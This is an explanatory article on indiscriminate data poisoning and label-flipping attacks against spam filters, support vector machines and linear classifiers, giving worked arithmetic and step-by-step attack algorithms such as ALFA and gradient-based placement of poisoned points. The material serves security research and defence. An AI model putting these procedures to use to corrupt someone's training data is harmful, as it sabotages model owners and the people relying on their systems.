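# Indiscriminate data poisoning and label-flipping attacks

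## What is an indiscriminate poisoning attack?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can change the behaviour. Deliberate tampering is called data poisoning. In an indiscriminate poisoning attack, also called an availability attack, the attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model makes more mistakes on inputs in general, rather than on particular ones. The attacker wants to make the model so unreliable that its owner gets little use from it or switches it off.

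Opportunities for such an attack are common because few developers produce all their training data themselves. Developers scrape the web, retrain filters on incoming mail and accept files from strangers. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) distinguish active attackers, who send corrupted samples directly to a chatbot, spam filter or dataset compiler, from passive attackers, who leave the samples on the web and wait for a scraper to collect them.

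The harm depends heavily on the model attacked. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled about 1% of a popular spam filter's training messages could make it unusable. Modern image classifiers have held up far better. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) call the existing attacks underwhelming. The best earlier attack added 3% poisoned data and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard deep network for images, by 5.54 percentage points. A central dispute in this literature is whether these classifiers are inherently hard to poison or the attacks have just been weak.

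### Training as loss minimization

Take a training set of n examples. Each consists of a list of features xᵢ, such as pixel brightnesses or word counts, and a label yᵢ. A loss function ℓ assigns every example a number that is small when the model's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. Training searches for the parameters w that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ‖w‖²

The second term, regularization, penalizes large weights so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the sample, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing loss on old data helps with new data only if both come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption. A poisoner violates this assumption, so the training algorithm still runs correctly, but on data that no longer represent the task.

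The simplest models here are linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features, s = w·x + b, and predict one class when s is positive and the other when it is negative. With two features, the points where s equals zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates an attack with stop signs on one side of such a line and speed-limit signs on the other. The poisoned points rotate the line until genuine stop signs lie on the wrong side.

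Three loss functions come up throughout the subject. The two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and m = y·s is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

| Loss | Formula | Value at m = 2 | At m = 0 | At m = −3 | Typical learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 | 4 | Support vector machine (SVM) |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 3.05 | Logistic regression |
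| Squared | ½(y − s)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | Least-squares and ridge regression |

An SVM is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap and penalizes points on the wrong side. Under its hinge loss, an example with m of 1 or more has zero loss, so only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the model. The squared loss also applies when y is a quantity, such as a price, and is the usual choice in that case.

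All three losses grow without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side, so a poisoner can give one example a large influence on training. For the squared loss, one example contributes a gradient of (s − y)x, which grows with both the error and the size of the features. A single mislabelled point with huge feature values can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones. If features have a fixed range, as pixels do, this influence is limited.

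Linear models with these losses are also convex. If the total loss is plotted as a surface over the space of possible weights, a convex learner's surface is a single bowl, and descending from any starting point leads to the same minimum loss. Adding a poisoned point's loss produces another bowl with its bottom in a different place, which an attacker who knows the data can calculate. A neural network's surface has many valleys, and the one where training ends depends on the starting point and the order of the data, so the effect of a poisoned point is much harder for the attacker to predict.

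### The goal, and two neighbouring attacks

An indiscriminate poisoning attack aims to lower a model's accuracy across the whole range of clean inputs. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one or a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, so the attacker must also tamper with inputs after training.

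In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured the difference between an indiscriminate attack and a backdoor. They trained logistic regression on 8,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on 2,000 others. Giving a random wrong label to 20% of the training images cut test accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square on 20% of the training images and relabelled them as zeros. Accuracy fell by only 0.25 points, or five test images, yet the model classified 98.84% of the other digits as zeros when they carried the square. The experiment used one fixed random seed, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the attacks is far too large to be noise.

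An attack that lowers overall accuracy is easier to notice than a targeted one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that routine monitoring of accuracy and similar metrics will usually expose availability poisoning. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes targeted attacks as insidious because they barely change overall performance. Visibility also rules out indiscriminate attacks in some scenarios. Cinà and colleagues point out that if a company outsources training to a dishonest contractor, a model with visibly reduced accuracy would fail the company's acceptance test. Indiscriminate attacks therefore belong mainly to settings where the victim trains the model on data that someone else supplies. Even in those settings, an owner who notices the damage still has to find the bad examples or go back to an older model.

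### What the attacker may do

Most work on these attacks assumes that the attacker can inject new examples but cannot change existing ones. Lu and colleagues consider this more realistic because the attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's database. An attacker who also chooses the label of each injected example has the most freedom, limited only by what counts as a valid input.

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples and leaves their features alone. It suits a dishonest annotator and takes almost no computation. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the features. This happens in practice on malware-analysis platforms, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus engines or other outside tools assign the label. In the extreme case, the attacker can perturb every training example. This is the setting of unlearnable examples, a proposed way for data owners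 to keep others from training on their data.

### What the attacker may know

Lu and colleagues sort indiscriminate attacks into three levels of knowledge:

- In a training-data-only attack, the attacker sees the training data and nothing else. Simple label flipping is an example.
- In a training-only attack, the attacker also knows the model and the training procedure, and can therefore rehearse the victim's training and measure the damage on separate validation data.
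- In a perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker has the test set too, and can tune the poison to the very examples that will measure its success.

Perfect knowledge is rarely plausible because companies tend to keep their test data private. Security researchers still tend to make generous assumptions about attackers; Barreno and colleagues say they would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. This is sensible for testing a defence, but the damage measured in a perfect-knowledge experiment is a poor guide to what an ordinary outsider could achieve.

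An attacker who does not know the victim's model can train a surrogate model on similar data, craft poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and gray-box in between. NIST lists label flipping as a black-box strategy and warns that it may need a large percentage of poisoned samples.

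### Measuring the budget and the damage

The poisoning budget, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share of the whole training set is λ = ε/(1+ε). If an attacker adds 300 examples to 10,000 clean ones, ε is 3% and λ is 0.03/1.03, or about 2.91%. The two values are close at small budgets but differ more at large ones. An attacker who doubles the training set has a budget of 100% but controls only half of the data, and λ stays below 100% however many examples the attacker adds.

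For this reason, a published percentage may not equal ε. Khan and Abusaqer's 20% is a share of the whole set, since they corrupted 1,600 of the 8,000 images in place. That left 6,400 clean images, so ε was 25%.

Researchers usually measure the damage by the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after training on clean data minus test accuracy after retraining on the poisoned set, in percentage points. The test data stay clean in both cases. In the digit experiment, the drop was 7.05 points. For regression, where models predict quantities rather than classes, researchers report the rise in mean squared error instead.

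Accuracy drops on different tasks are not directly comparable, because the accuracy of random guessing can differ between tasks. A filter that classifies an even mix of two classes with 95% accuracy is no better than guessing after a drop of 45 points, while a ten-class model that starts at 95% would have to lose 85 points to reach that level.

### The 2006 taxonomy and the attack on SpamBayes

Poisoning began as a problem in computer security. NIST traces the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for detecting internet worms. In the same year Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, supplied much of the vocabulary still in use. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that classifies network events as normal or hostile, and they described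 attacks on it along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns a particular point or a small set of points, and an indiscriminate attack a very general class of them.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets hostile events classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable.

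In these terms, indiscriminate poisoning is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. Later writers often treat "indiscriminate" and "availability" as synonyms, but they were independent in the original scheme. For example, corrupting a mail filter so that it blocks one competitor's messages is a targeted availability attack.

Two years later, Nelson and colleagues turned the scheme into a working attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of p/(p + q), where p is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word and q is the fraction of legitimate messages that do. It smooths these scores, combines up to 150 of the most informative into a message score between 0 and 1, and labels the message legitimate (up to 0.15), unsure (up to 0.9) or spam (above 0.9).

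The attackers assumed only that they could send emails to the victim and that the victim would later train a spam filter on them as spam. They filled each message with an entire dictionary. Training on such a message raises the spam score of every word in it, including words that legitimate correspondents use.

A small calculation shows why a few messages are enough. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and a rare word occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and one of the spam messages. The word's raw spam score is about 0.05. After 101 dictionary emails are added, the word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. A common word that occurs in 1,000 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages moves only from 0.05 to 0.13. The attack works mainly by raising the scores of uncommon words, because 101 extra occurrences far outnumber the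 genuine ones.

Adding a word to the attack never lowers the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The best possible attack email would therefore contain every word that could occur. Because that is not feasible, Nelson and colleagues approximated it with two lists, the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a body of Usenet postings. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

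They tested the attacks on a public corpus of Enron emails, training the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack emails (ε = 1.01%, λ = 1%) made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail in the Usenet version of the attack. A follow-up by Barreno and colleagues used smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination. The filter recognized 97% of legitimate mail without an attack, 66% after the Aspell attack, 47% after the Usenet attack and 4.6% after a simulation of the ideal attack with every word.

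The filter meanwhile became better at catching spam, with its accuracy on spam rising from 80% to 99% under the Usenet attack. On an equal mix of spam and legitimate mail, counting "unsure" as an error, overall accuracy fell from 88.5% to 73%. That drop understates the harm to the user, because all of the added errors were on mail that the user wanted to read.

However, the attack was crude enough for a simple defence to stop it. The researchers caught every dictionary email by testing each new message's effect on a small filter before accepting it for training. The 1% figure also understates the attacker's share of the training data, because it counts messages, while SpamBayes learns from words. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 204 attack emails in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. With 101 emails, the ratio was still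 about three to one, so most of the words in the training data came from the attacker.

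## How much damage can an attacker do by flipping labels?

In a two-class problem, an attacker who can change only labels can only choose whether to flip each one. The damage depends on how many labels the attacker flips and which ones. The flip rate, ρ, is the share of training labels the attacker flips. It equals the poisoned share λ, and the budget ε is slightly larger, at ρ/(1−ρ).

### The arithmetic of random flips

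Suppose that an example with certain features belongs to the positive class with probability η, and that the attacker flips every label independently with probability ρ. A label can then be positive for two reasons. Either it was positive and the attacker left it alone, which has probability (1−ρ)η, or it was negative and the attacker flipped it, which has probability ρ(1−η). The new probability of a positive label is the sum:

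(1−ρ)η + ρ(1−η) = (1−2ρ)η + ρ

With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, the probability of a positive label falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.66, but positive is still the better guess. Random flips at any rate below 50% leave the best decision unchanged for every input, because the new probability minus one half equals (1−2ρ)(η − ½), which has the same sign as η − ½ whenever ρ is below ½.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a result that goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988: if each label is flipped at random with probability ρ, a classifier's expected error on the noisy labels is ρ + (1−2ρ) times its true error. At ρ = 0.3, a classifier with a true error of 5% disagrees with 32% of the noisy labels, and one with a true error of 15% disagrees with 36%. The better classifier still has the lower error, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, so the learner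 needs more data to detect it. Diochnos derives a bound in which the sufficient number of examples grows as 1/(1−2ρ)², which is 6.25 times as many as with clean labels at a flip rate of 30% and 100 times as many at 45%.

With ten classes, random flips are even less effective. If the attacker replaces a fraction ρ of the labels, each with one of the nine wrong ones at random, a class with probability p ends up with probability (1 − 10ρ/9)p + ρ/9. The ranking of the classes by probability stays the same until ρ reaches 90%. For example, if an image is certainly a 7 and the flip rate is 80%, copies of that image would carry the label 7 in 20% of cases and each other label in only 8.9%, so a learner with enough copies would still get it right.

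### What random flips cost in practice

These results describe an ideal learner, which has plenty of data and picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. Neural networks trained on large, noisily labelled datasets can come fairly close to this ideal. Ordinary linear models fall short of it, partly because their data are limited and partly because they minimize a convex loss instead of the number of errors, which can lead to a worse classifier even when the noise is random.

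Khan and Abusaqer measured the shortfall at three flip rates. Besides logistic regression, they trained a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. They also repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as the MNIST digits. The accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

| Classifier | Digits, 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | Clothing, 5% flipped | 10% | 20% |
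|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear SVM | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Flipping 5% of the digit labels lowered logistic regression's test accuracy by 2.4 points and the forest's by 0.55 points, or 11 of the 2,000 test images. The forest's accuracy does not fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so most of its variation across flip rates is probably due to chance.

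Overfitting is a likely reason for the contrast. The images have 784 pixels, so a linear model with ten classes has 7,850 parameters to fit to 8,000 images, enough to fit many of the wrong labels. A single decision tree also fits wrong labels, but each wrong label affects only a small region of inputs, and the other trees can outvote that tree. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this explanation. They also did not test chosen flips, so the forest's resilience to random errors is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who carefully chose which labels to flip.

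### Why chosen flips do more damage

Suppose a spam filter looks only at who sent an email. It is trained on 1,000 emails, 100 from each of ten senders. Five senders send only spam and the other five send none. The filter classifies each sender's mail by the majority of that sender's training labels. If an attacker flips 102 labels at random, about ten of each sender's 100 labels will be wrong. Every majority stays correct, so the filter makes no mistakes.

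If the attacker instead concentrates the same 102 flips on two senders, 51 each, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by 51 to 49 for both senders, and the filter misclassifies all their mail. No flips go to senders whose majority label stays correct. If all senders are equally active, the filter's error rate rises from zero to 20%.

Diochnos proves a general version of this. The learner chooses among rules that depend only on how many of an input's yes-or-no features are "yes", so it too takes a majority vote within groups. For any error rate below 50%, an attacker can force at least that much error by flipping slightly more than half that percentage of the labels, provided there are enough features and data. The sharp contrast with random flipping comes entirely from letting the attacker choose which labels to flip.

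SVMs have no separate groups to capture, but flipping some labels still affects training more than flipping others. An example well inside its own class, with m = 3, has a hinge loss of 0 under its true label and 4 under the false one. For an example close to the boundary, with m = 0.2, the loss rises only from 0.8 to 1.2. Flipping the first example's label therefore adds much more loss, which training can reduce by moving the boundary. An honest annotator is also less likely to make that mistake, since the hard cases are the ones near the boundary.

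### Why the best flips are hard to find

Each flip moves the decision boundary, which changes how much damage every other flip would do, so an attacker can't rank the examples by the damage each flip does alone. This makes the search a bilevel problem, in which the attacker chooses the labels and can measure the damage only after the victim trains on them. In principle the attacker has to retrain the model for every possible set of flips.

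Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the most damaging set of 20 labels to flip out of 300 by exhaustive search. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ such sets. Xiao et al. gave up after running the search for a month on a 12-core workstation.

A better exact method may not help much. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that a closely related problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem is to find the fewest label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and also gives one chosen test point the class the attacker wants.

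The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, a standard hard problem that asks for the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link. Gupta and colleagues turn each node into a negative training example and each link into a positive one. They arrange the features so that, for a boundary through the origin, a link's score is the sum of the scores of its two nodes and the test point. The attacker wants the test point to be negative. A link can then stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive score, which requires flipping that node's label. Flipping the link's own label instead never reduces the total number of flips, because flipping one of its nodes also takes one flip and may let other links stay positive too. The minimum number of flips therefore equals the size of the smallest cover, so a fast method for finding the fewest flips would also be a fast method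 for finding the smallest cover.

This result concerns targeted attacks and does not settle how hard it is to maximize a model's overall error. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) describe that problem as also NP-hard for SVMs. Neither result should reassure defenders much, because an attacker needs only a damaging set of flips, not the best one. Targeted attacks can also require very few flips. Gupta and colleagues found that flipping two labels in a set of several thousand handwritten digits was enough to make a linear classifier read one particular 0 as a 4.

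### Optimized attacks on support vector machines

The earliest of these attacks sampled sets of flips instead of searching all of them. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) generated many candidate sets, retrained the SVM on each and kept the one that produced the highest test error. They favoured examples that the clean SVM classified confidently. They also drew a random line through the data and favoured positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, so that the flips would turn the boundary in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

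Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced sampling with optimization. Their algorithm, ALFA, looks for labels that seem badly wrong to the clean SVM but that a poisoned SVM would fit well. Training on such labels should produce a model that does well on the poisoned data and badly on the original data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data, and record each example's hinge loss under its true label and under the opposite one.
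2. Choose the flips that have a high loss under the clean SVM and a low loss under the current poisoned SVM. Allow fractional flips, anywhere from 0 to 1, which turns a combinatorial search into a linear program that standard software solves quickly.
3. Train a new poisoned SVM on the result, using the fractions as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the choice settles, then flip the labels with the largest fractions, up to the budget.

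ALFA has no poisoned SVM in the first round, so it sets that SVM's losses to zero and selects the confidently classified examples furthest from the boundary. Later rounds revise that choice based on how the victim would respond. The procedure usually settled within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples.

They first tried ALFA on artificial two-dimensional data, flipping 20 of the 100 training labels. The SVM used an RBF kernel, a similarity function that allows curved boundaries. Its error rose from 3.2% to 32.4% when a straight line separated the classes and from 5.1% to 40.8% when a parabola did. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error.

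They then turned to ten public datasets, drawing 200 training examples from each, and measured how many labels an attacker must flip to push the SVM to 50% error, which is no better than guessing. For comparison, they also flipped the labels nearest the boundary first and the labels furthest from it first. Averaged over the ten datasets, the required flip rates were:

| Which labels the attacker flips | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
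|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Choosing carefully which labels to flip makes a large difference, but for linear SVMs, ALFA's optimization is almost no better than the simple furthest-first rule. Furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets, and on one dataset of DNA sequences, random flipping needed fewer than either. ALFA has a clear advantage against SVMs with a curved boundary, and on five datasets it reduced the SVM to guessing by flipping fewer than 10% of the labels.

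Some of that weakness comes from the tiny training sets. For the RBF kernel, the average share of labels ALFA had to flip to reach 50% error rose from 8.0% with 100 examples to 11.0% with 200 and 12.6% with 300. With fewer examples, each label affects the boundary over a wider area. Some of these SVMs must also have been poor to begin with, since on the dataset covtype, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels was enough to reduce the RBF SVM to guessing. The linear SVM required roughly 26–30% at all three sizes. That is far more than the 1% budget with which the dictionary attack crippled SpamBayes, but 50% error is also a much harsher standard than making a filter bad enough that its owner would switch it off.

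Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also attacked a version of the SVM that Biggio and colleagues had designed to withstand wrong labels. It coped with random flips, but ALFA still greatly reduced its accuracy. Robustness to honest annotation errors is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

### Other ways to search

In a paper that first appeared in 2015, Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three alternatives. They assumed the attacker knows the training data and the model completely, and they used the loss on the original, correctly labelled training data as a stand-in for test error.

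The first alternative lets labels take any value in a range instead of only +1 or −1. A small change in a label then causes a small, calculable change in the SVM, so the attacker can follow the gradient towards higher loss. The algorithm retrains the SVM after each step and converts the labels that have moved most into real flips, one at a time. The second refines the sampling method of Biggio and colleagues and keeps the candidate set of flips that tilts the boundary furthest from where clean data would put it. The third, correlated clusters, maintains a small population of flip sets. It changes them at random, keeps the changes that raise the error and discards the least damaging sets.

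The researchers tested the attacks on artificial data with 200 training points, 20 flips (10%) and 800 test points. Correlated clusters did the most damage in the two cases where the SVM's boundary suited the data. In the more damaging case, an RBF kernel on classes separated by a parabola, the error rose from 2.5% to 21.75%. The final error was a little over twice the flip rate, about the same ratio as in the example of the ten senders. The gradient and tilting methods beat ALFA on data that a straight line could separate but not on the parabola, so no one relaxation is best everywhere. Random flips did less damage, even though the researchers used the most damaging of ten draws.

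The experiment also qualified earlier advice from theorists, who had recommended bounded kernels such as RBF because they limit how much one extreme example can influence an SVM. This limit helps when an attacker can move an example arbitrarily far away, but a label flipper changes only labels. A flexible boundary can make an SVM more vulnerable to flips, because a few well-placed wrong labels can bend it.

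### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

All of these attackers know the victim's model. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption and extended the attack to logistic regression and other linear learners.

Their attacker first chooses target weights w*, which are the weights of a bad model that the poisoned training should produce. To lower accuracy, the attacker gets these weights by training a model on the data with every label inverted. For a linear SVM, the result is a model that always predicts the opposite class from the clean model. The attacker can flip only some of the labels, so it looks for the permitted set of flips that brings the direction of the victim's weights w as close as possible to that of w*. Closeness is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, w·w*/(‖w‖‖w*‖), which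 is −1 for the clean SVM and would be 1 if the attack succeeded completely.

Zhao and colleagues again allow fractional flips during the search. They move the fractions in the direction that increases the cosine, scale them back to fit the budget, flip the labels with the largest fractions and retrain. Calculating the exact direction would require differentiating through the whole of training, so they approximate it. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of its training examples, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ is the influence that training gives to example i. They treat the influences as fixed, so that changing label yᵢ moves w in proportion to αᵢxᵢ. But αᵢ is zero for examples safely on the right side of the margin, so the approximation treats flipping them as having no effect, even though they are often the best ones to flip. They start each attack from 50 random sets of fractions and keep the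 best result, which would compensate for some of this.

When the victim's model is unknown, the attacker runs the same search against a surrogate. Zhao and colleagues crafted flips against five surrogates and tested them on eight kinds of victim model, using five public datasets that included spam and credit data. Flips crafted against linear surrogates transferred significantly better than those crafted against nonlinear ones. One plausible reason is that flips against a linear model have to shift the overall trend of the data, which any learner will pick up, while flips against a flexible model can exploit bends that only that model would fit. In a two-dimensional demonstration with 100 points, the search chose very similar points for all five models, and 20 flips moved each model's boundary close to one the researchers had picked in advance. An attacker therefore does not need to know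 the learning algorithm, although this attack still requires the training data.

### Flipping labels while the model trains

In some systems the attacker can keep changing labels during training. For example, several participants may train a shared model, each computing a gradient on its own data and sending it to a server that averages the gradients. A dishonest participant can send any vector in place of its true gradient, and such gradient attacks can ruin the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied how much of this damage a participant can still do if it can only flip labels.

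The attack targets logistic regression with labels 0 and 1. On each pass through the data, the attacker chooses labels again for the examples it controls. It works out the direction Δ in which honest training would move the weights, then computes Δ·x for each of its examples. Setting a label to 1 pulls the weights towards x, and setting it to 0 pushes them away. To oppose the honest update, the attacker therefore uses label 1 where Δ·x is negative and label 0 where it is positive.

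The attack held accuracy near random guessing while controlling less than 25% of the data and flipping a modest number of labels within that share. For a fixed number of flips, it did more damage when the attacker could choose them from a larger pool of examples. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi call this the first evidence that label flipping alone can make a model unusable. That claim is hard to accept, because ALFA had driven SVMs to 50% error in 2012. The newer attacker also has two large advantages over an ordinary poisoner, because it can choose labels during training and watch the weights change.

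However, their selection rule is weaker than they suggest. When the attacker can flip only some of the labels it controls, the rule picks the examples with the most negative Δ·x, even those already labeled 1, where there is nothing to gain. It also skips examples with large positive Δ·x, where changing a 1 to a 0 would do as much harm. The rule is optimal only if the attacker can flip every label it controls, so a better rule might need fewer flips.

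El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compare label flipping with gradient attacks geometrically, by the updates each attacker can produce. They don't compare the accuracy of the model after each attack at the same budget. A gradient attacker can push the weights in any direction. Flipping a label only adds or subtracts the feature vector of an existing example, so a label-flipping attacker is limited to combinations of those vectors. An attacker who can also write the features escapes this limit, because a single new example can push the weights in a direction that no genuine example does.

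## How are poisoned points computed against a support vector machine?

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how an attacker who controls features as well as labels can choose where to put a poisoned example. The attacker starts with an ordinary mislabelled example and changes its features a little at a time, always in the direction that most increases the SVM's loss on clean data. The paper first appeared at ICML, which gave it a Test of Time Award in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

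It is difficult to find the direction in which to move a poisoned example. The example affects predictions on clean data only through the trained SVM, so the attacker has to predict how the SVM will change when the example moves.

### The three groups of training points

A linear SVM has weights w and an offset b that minimize

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

This is the regularized hinge loss again, except that the constant C now multiplies the loss instead of the penalty, so a large C means weak regularization. In the weighted sum w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, each influence αᵢ lies between 0 and C. The influences satisfy Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so the two classes have equal total influence.

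Let gᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1. The optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, link gᵢ to αᵢ and sort the training examples into three groups:

| Group | Position | gᵢ | Influence αᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | On the correct side, beyond the margin | Positive | 0 |
| Margin points | Exactly on the margin | 0 | Between 0 and C |
| Error points | Inside the margin or on the wrong side | Negative | C |

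Removing the reserve points would not change the SVM, and error points already have the maximum influence. When the data changes slightly, only the margin points can adjust their influence.

### How the SVM responds to a small move

Suppose the attacker adds a point xₚ with a false label yₚ, and it is an error point, so its influence αₚ is C. If the attacker then moves the point by a small enough amount, no example changes group. The influences of reserve and error points therefore don't change, and every margin point stays exactly on the margin.

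Write Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), and d for a small change. For each margin point i, gᵢ has to remain zero, which gives

Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ dαⱼ + αₚ dQᵢₚ + yᵢ db = 0

where j runs over the margin points. The first term is the effect of their changing influences, the second is the direct pull of the moved poison, and the third is the shift in the offset. The classes must also keep equal total influence, so Σⱼ yⱼ dαⱼ = 0. With 20 margin points, this makes 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. The attacker can solve them without retraining the SVM.

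The attacker measures the damage on a separate set of clean validation examples. Their total hinge loss L is the sum of −gₖ over every validation example k whose gₖ is negative. Differentiating gₖ in the same way gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the poisoned point:

∇L = −Σₖ ( Σⱼ Qₖⱼ ∂αⱼ/∂xₚ + αₚ ∂Qₖₚ/∂xₚ + yₖ ∂b/∂xₚ )

The linear equations give the derivatives of αⱼ and b. Biggio and colleagues print their final formula without the leading minus sign, so following it would decrease the objective the attacker is trying to increase. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) includes the sign. The 2012 derivation also leaves out terms that are needed when a poisoned point lies exactly on the margin, because the point's own influence then changes too.

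For a linear SVM, any part of the poisoned point's move that runs parallel to the lines joining the margin points is cancelled by those points, and only the remaining part changes the weight vector w.

In a simple example, an SVM with C = 1 is trained on ten positive examples at (1, 0) and ten negative ones at (−1, 0). It learns w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so it uses only the first feature. The attacker then adds a copy of a positive example, labelled negative. The boundary does not move, because the total influence of the genuine positive examples rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and cancels the poisoned point's influence. Moving the poisoned point slightly to the right does not move the boundary either.

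Moving the poisoned point up has a different result because no genuine example varies in the second feature, so the margin points cannot cancel its effect on the weights. With the poisoned point at (1, h), the weights become (1, −h). At h = 1 the boundary has turned by 45 degrees, and a clean positive input at (0.8, 1) scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is on the wrong side.

### The attack loop

The full attack repeats this calculation many times:

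1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
3. Add the copy to the training set and update the SVM.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the copy's features.
5. Move the copy a short, fixed distance in that direction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the validation loss almost stops rising.

The attack avoids slow retraining from scratch at every step by using a method from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, which adds examples to a trained SVM one by one. The method solves the same kind of linear equations, finds the largest change possible before some example switches group, updates the groups and continues. This gives the same exact solution as full training.

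The steps have to be short because the gradient is valid only while the groups stay the same. In the example above, the poisoned point reaches the margin of its false class at h = √2, or about 1.41, and stops being an error point. From there on the second weight is −2/h, so moving the point further up reduces the damage, although a gradient computed just below 1.41 would indicate that it increases the damage.

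Biggio and colleagues chose a small fixed step because testing several step lengths would have required computationally demanding updates to the SVM. Demontis and colleagues later tested up to 20 lengths per step, and their attacks typically converged after about a hundred steps.

The attacker also needs to limit where the poisoned point can go, because a more distant point can have more influence on a linear SVM and the validation loss can grow without limit. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) sets a minimum and maximum value for every feature and moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside.

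A harder problem is that the validation loss is not a convex function of the poisoned point's position, even though SVM training is convex. Gradient ascent from one starting point may therefore end at a poor local maximum. It may also stall if the copied example starts too close to its new class, because the example can then become a reserve point, which has no influence on the SVM and gives a gradient of zero. Restarting from several examples and keeping the best result reduces these risks but does not remove them.

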